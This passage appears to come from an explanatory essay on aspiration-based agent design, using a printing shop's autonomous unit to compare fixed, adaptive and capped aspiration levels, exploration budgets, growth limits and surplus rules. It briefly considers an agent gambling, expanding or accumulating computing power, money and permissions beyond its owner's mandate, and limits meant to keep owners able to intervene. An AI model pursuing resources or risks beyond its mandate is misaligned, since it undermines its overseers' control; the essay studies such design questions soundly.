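A fixed level causes trouble in a lasting slump. If the shop can't earn more than $50,000, a unit with a level of $60,000 falls short every year and keeps searching, perhaps taking larger risks each time. The owner could instead let the level follow results but never rise above the mandate. The table compares the levels at the start of each year when the unit closes half the gap between its level and each result.

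| Year | Profit that year | Fixed level | Level that adapts freely | Level that adapts up to the mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $75,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| 2 | $75,000 | $60,000 | $67,500 | $60,000 |
| 3 | $50,000 | $60,000 | $71,250 | $60,000 |
| 4 | $50,000 | $60,000 | $60,625 | $55,000 |
| 5 | $70,000 | $60,000 | $55,313 | $52,500 |
| 6 | $70,000 | $60,000 | $62,656 | $60,000 |

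In the first bad year, the unit with the freely adapting level falls $21,250 short, while the other two fall $10,000 short. In the second, the unit with the capped level falls $5,000 short, so it is under less pressure to gamble than the unit with the fixed level.

The drawback of the capped rule appears in year 5, when the unit would have been satisfied with $52,500, less than the owner's $60,000. The shop earned $70,000 anyway because the market had recovered. If the recovery had depended on finding new customers, the unit might have stopped looking before it reached $60,000. This loss would be permanent if the owner let the level fall but never rise again.

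### Learning without a higher standard

A unit that doesn't respond to success may miss much better opportunities. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, describes someone who wants a hotel room that costs no more than $150. As a satisficer, he treats rooms at $149, $100 and $1 alike, and he ignores a rewards program if his aspirations don't mention one. The printing shop's unit could earn $60,000 from wedding invitations without finding out that hospital forms would bring in $90,000. The owner may not mind missing the extra $30,000, but if the invitation business collapses, the unit has to start its search knowing nothing about the alternatives.

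Pushing the unit's aspiration level upward would make it look for alternatives, but only by making it dissatisfied with results the owner considers good enough. The owner could instead leave the level unchanged, give the unit a small yearly budget for trials, and have it report what it learns. In the earlier example with options paying 4, 7 and 10, one trial of each is enough to find the best. When payoffs vary at random, reliable comparisons take more trials and cost more.

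This arrangement separates what the unit believes it could earn from what it has to earn. The unit can forecast $90,000 from hospital work and still be satisfied with $60,000. The owner then has to read the reports and decide whether to switch. This takes time, and the decision may come too late if the unit has to answer a contract offer by Friday. The records also have to label the figures clearly so that a successor doesn't mistake a forecast for a target.

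### Ceilings and surplus

Capping an agent's aspiration level doesn't necessarily stop the agent from pursuing more. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (2025) describes learning agents whose aspiration levels move between a fixed floor and a fixed ceiling. An action whose reward falls short of the level gets less reinforcement than the reward alone would give it. An action whose reward exceeds the level gets reinforcement in line with its full reward, so the agent can keep learning to prefer higher rewards even when its level is at the ceiling.

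A ceiling on profit penalizes efficiency. If the shop is on course to earn $75,000 and may not exceed $65,000, the unit has to turn customers away or waste $10,000. A ceiling on size, such as six employees and one press, prevents expansion without that penalty, but the unit then can't hire when a good customer doubles its orders unless the owner approves an exception.

A limit on the speed of growth is weaker than either. Yang would make increases in computing power, money and permissions gradual and visible, which gives the owner time to intervene. But if nobody intervenes, a budget that grows by 5% a quarter still doubles in about three and a half years.

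The owner also has to decide what happens to any surplus. In *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm*, a surplus lowers the next target. A robot buys apples for a household that eats 21 a week and likes to keep five in stock. The weekly target is 21 + (5 − x), where x is the current stock, so the robot has to buy 18 apples if eight are left over and 24 if two are.

For the printing shop, this would mean paying the owner $60,000 a year and keeping the rest in a reserve. After a year with a profit of $75,000, the unit would need only $45,000 the next year to pay the owner and return the reserve to its intended size. But the unit may then neglect customers it will need later.

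The rule also raises the target after a bad year. If the unit earns a profit of only $45,000 one year, it has to earn $75,000 the next to refill the reserve. After two such years it has to earn $90,000, more than the shop has ever made. The unit might well expand or gamble to reach that figure, even though the owner has never asked for more than $60,000 a year. The owner could limit the extra amount to $5,000 a year, but the reserve would then take six years to recover from the two bad years and might run out if another slump came first.
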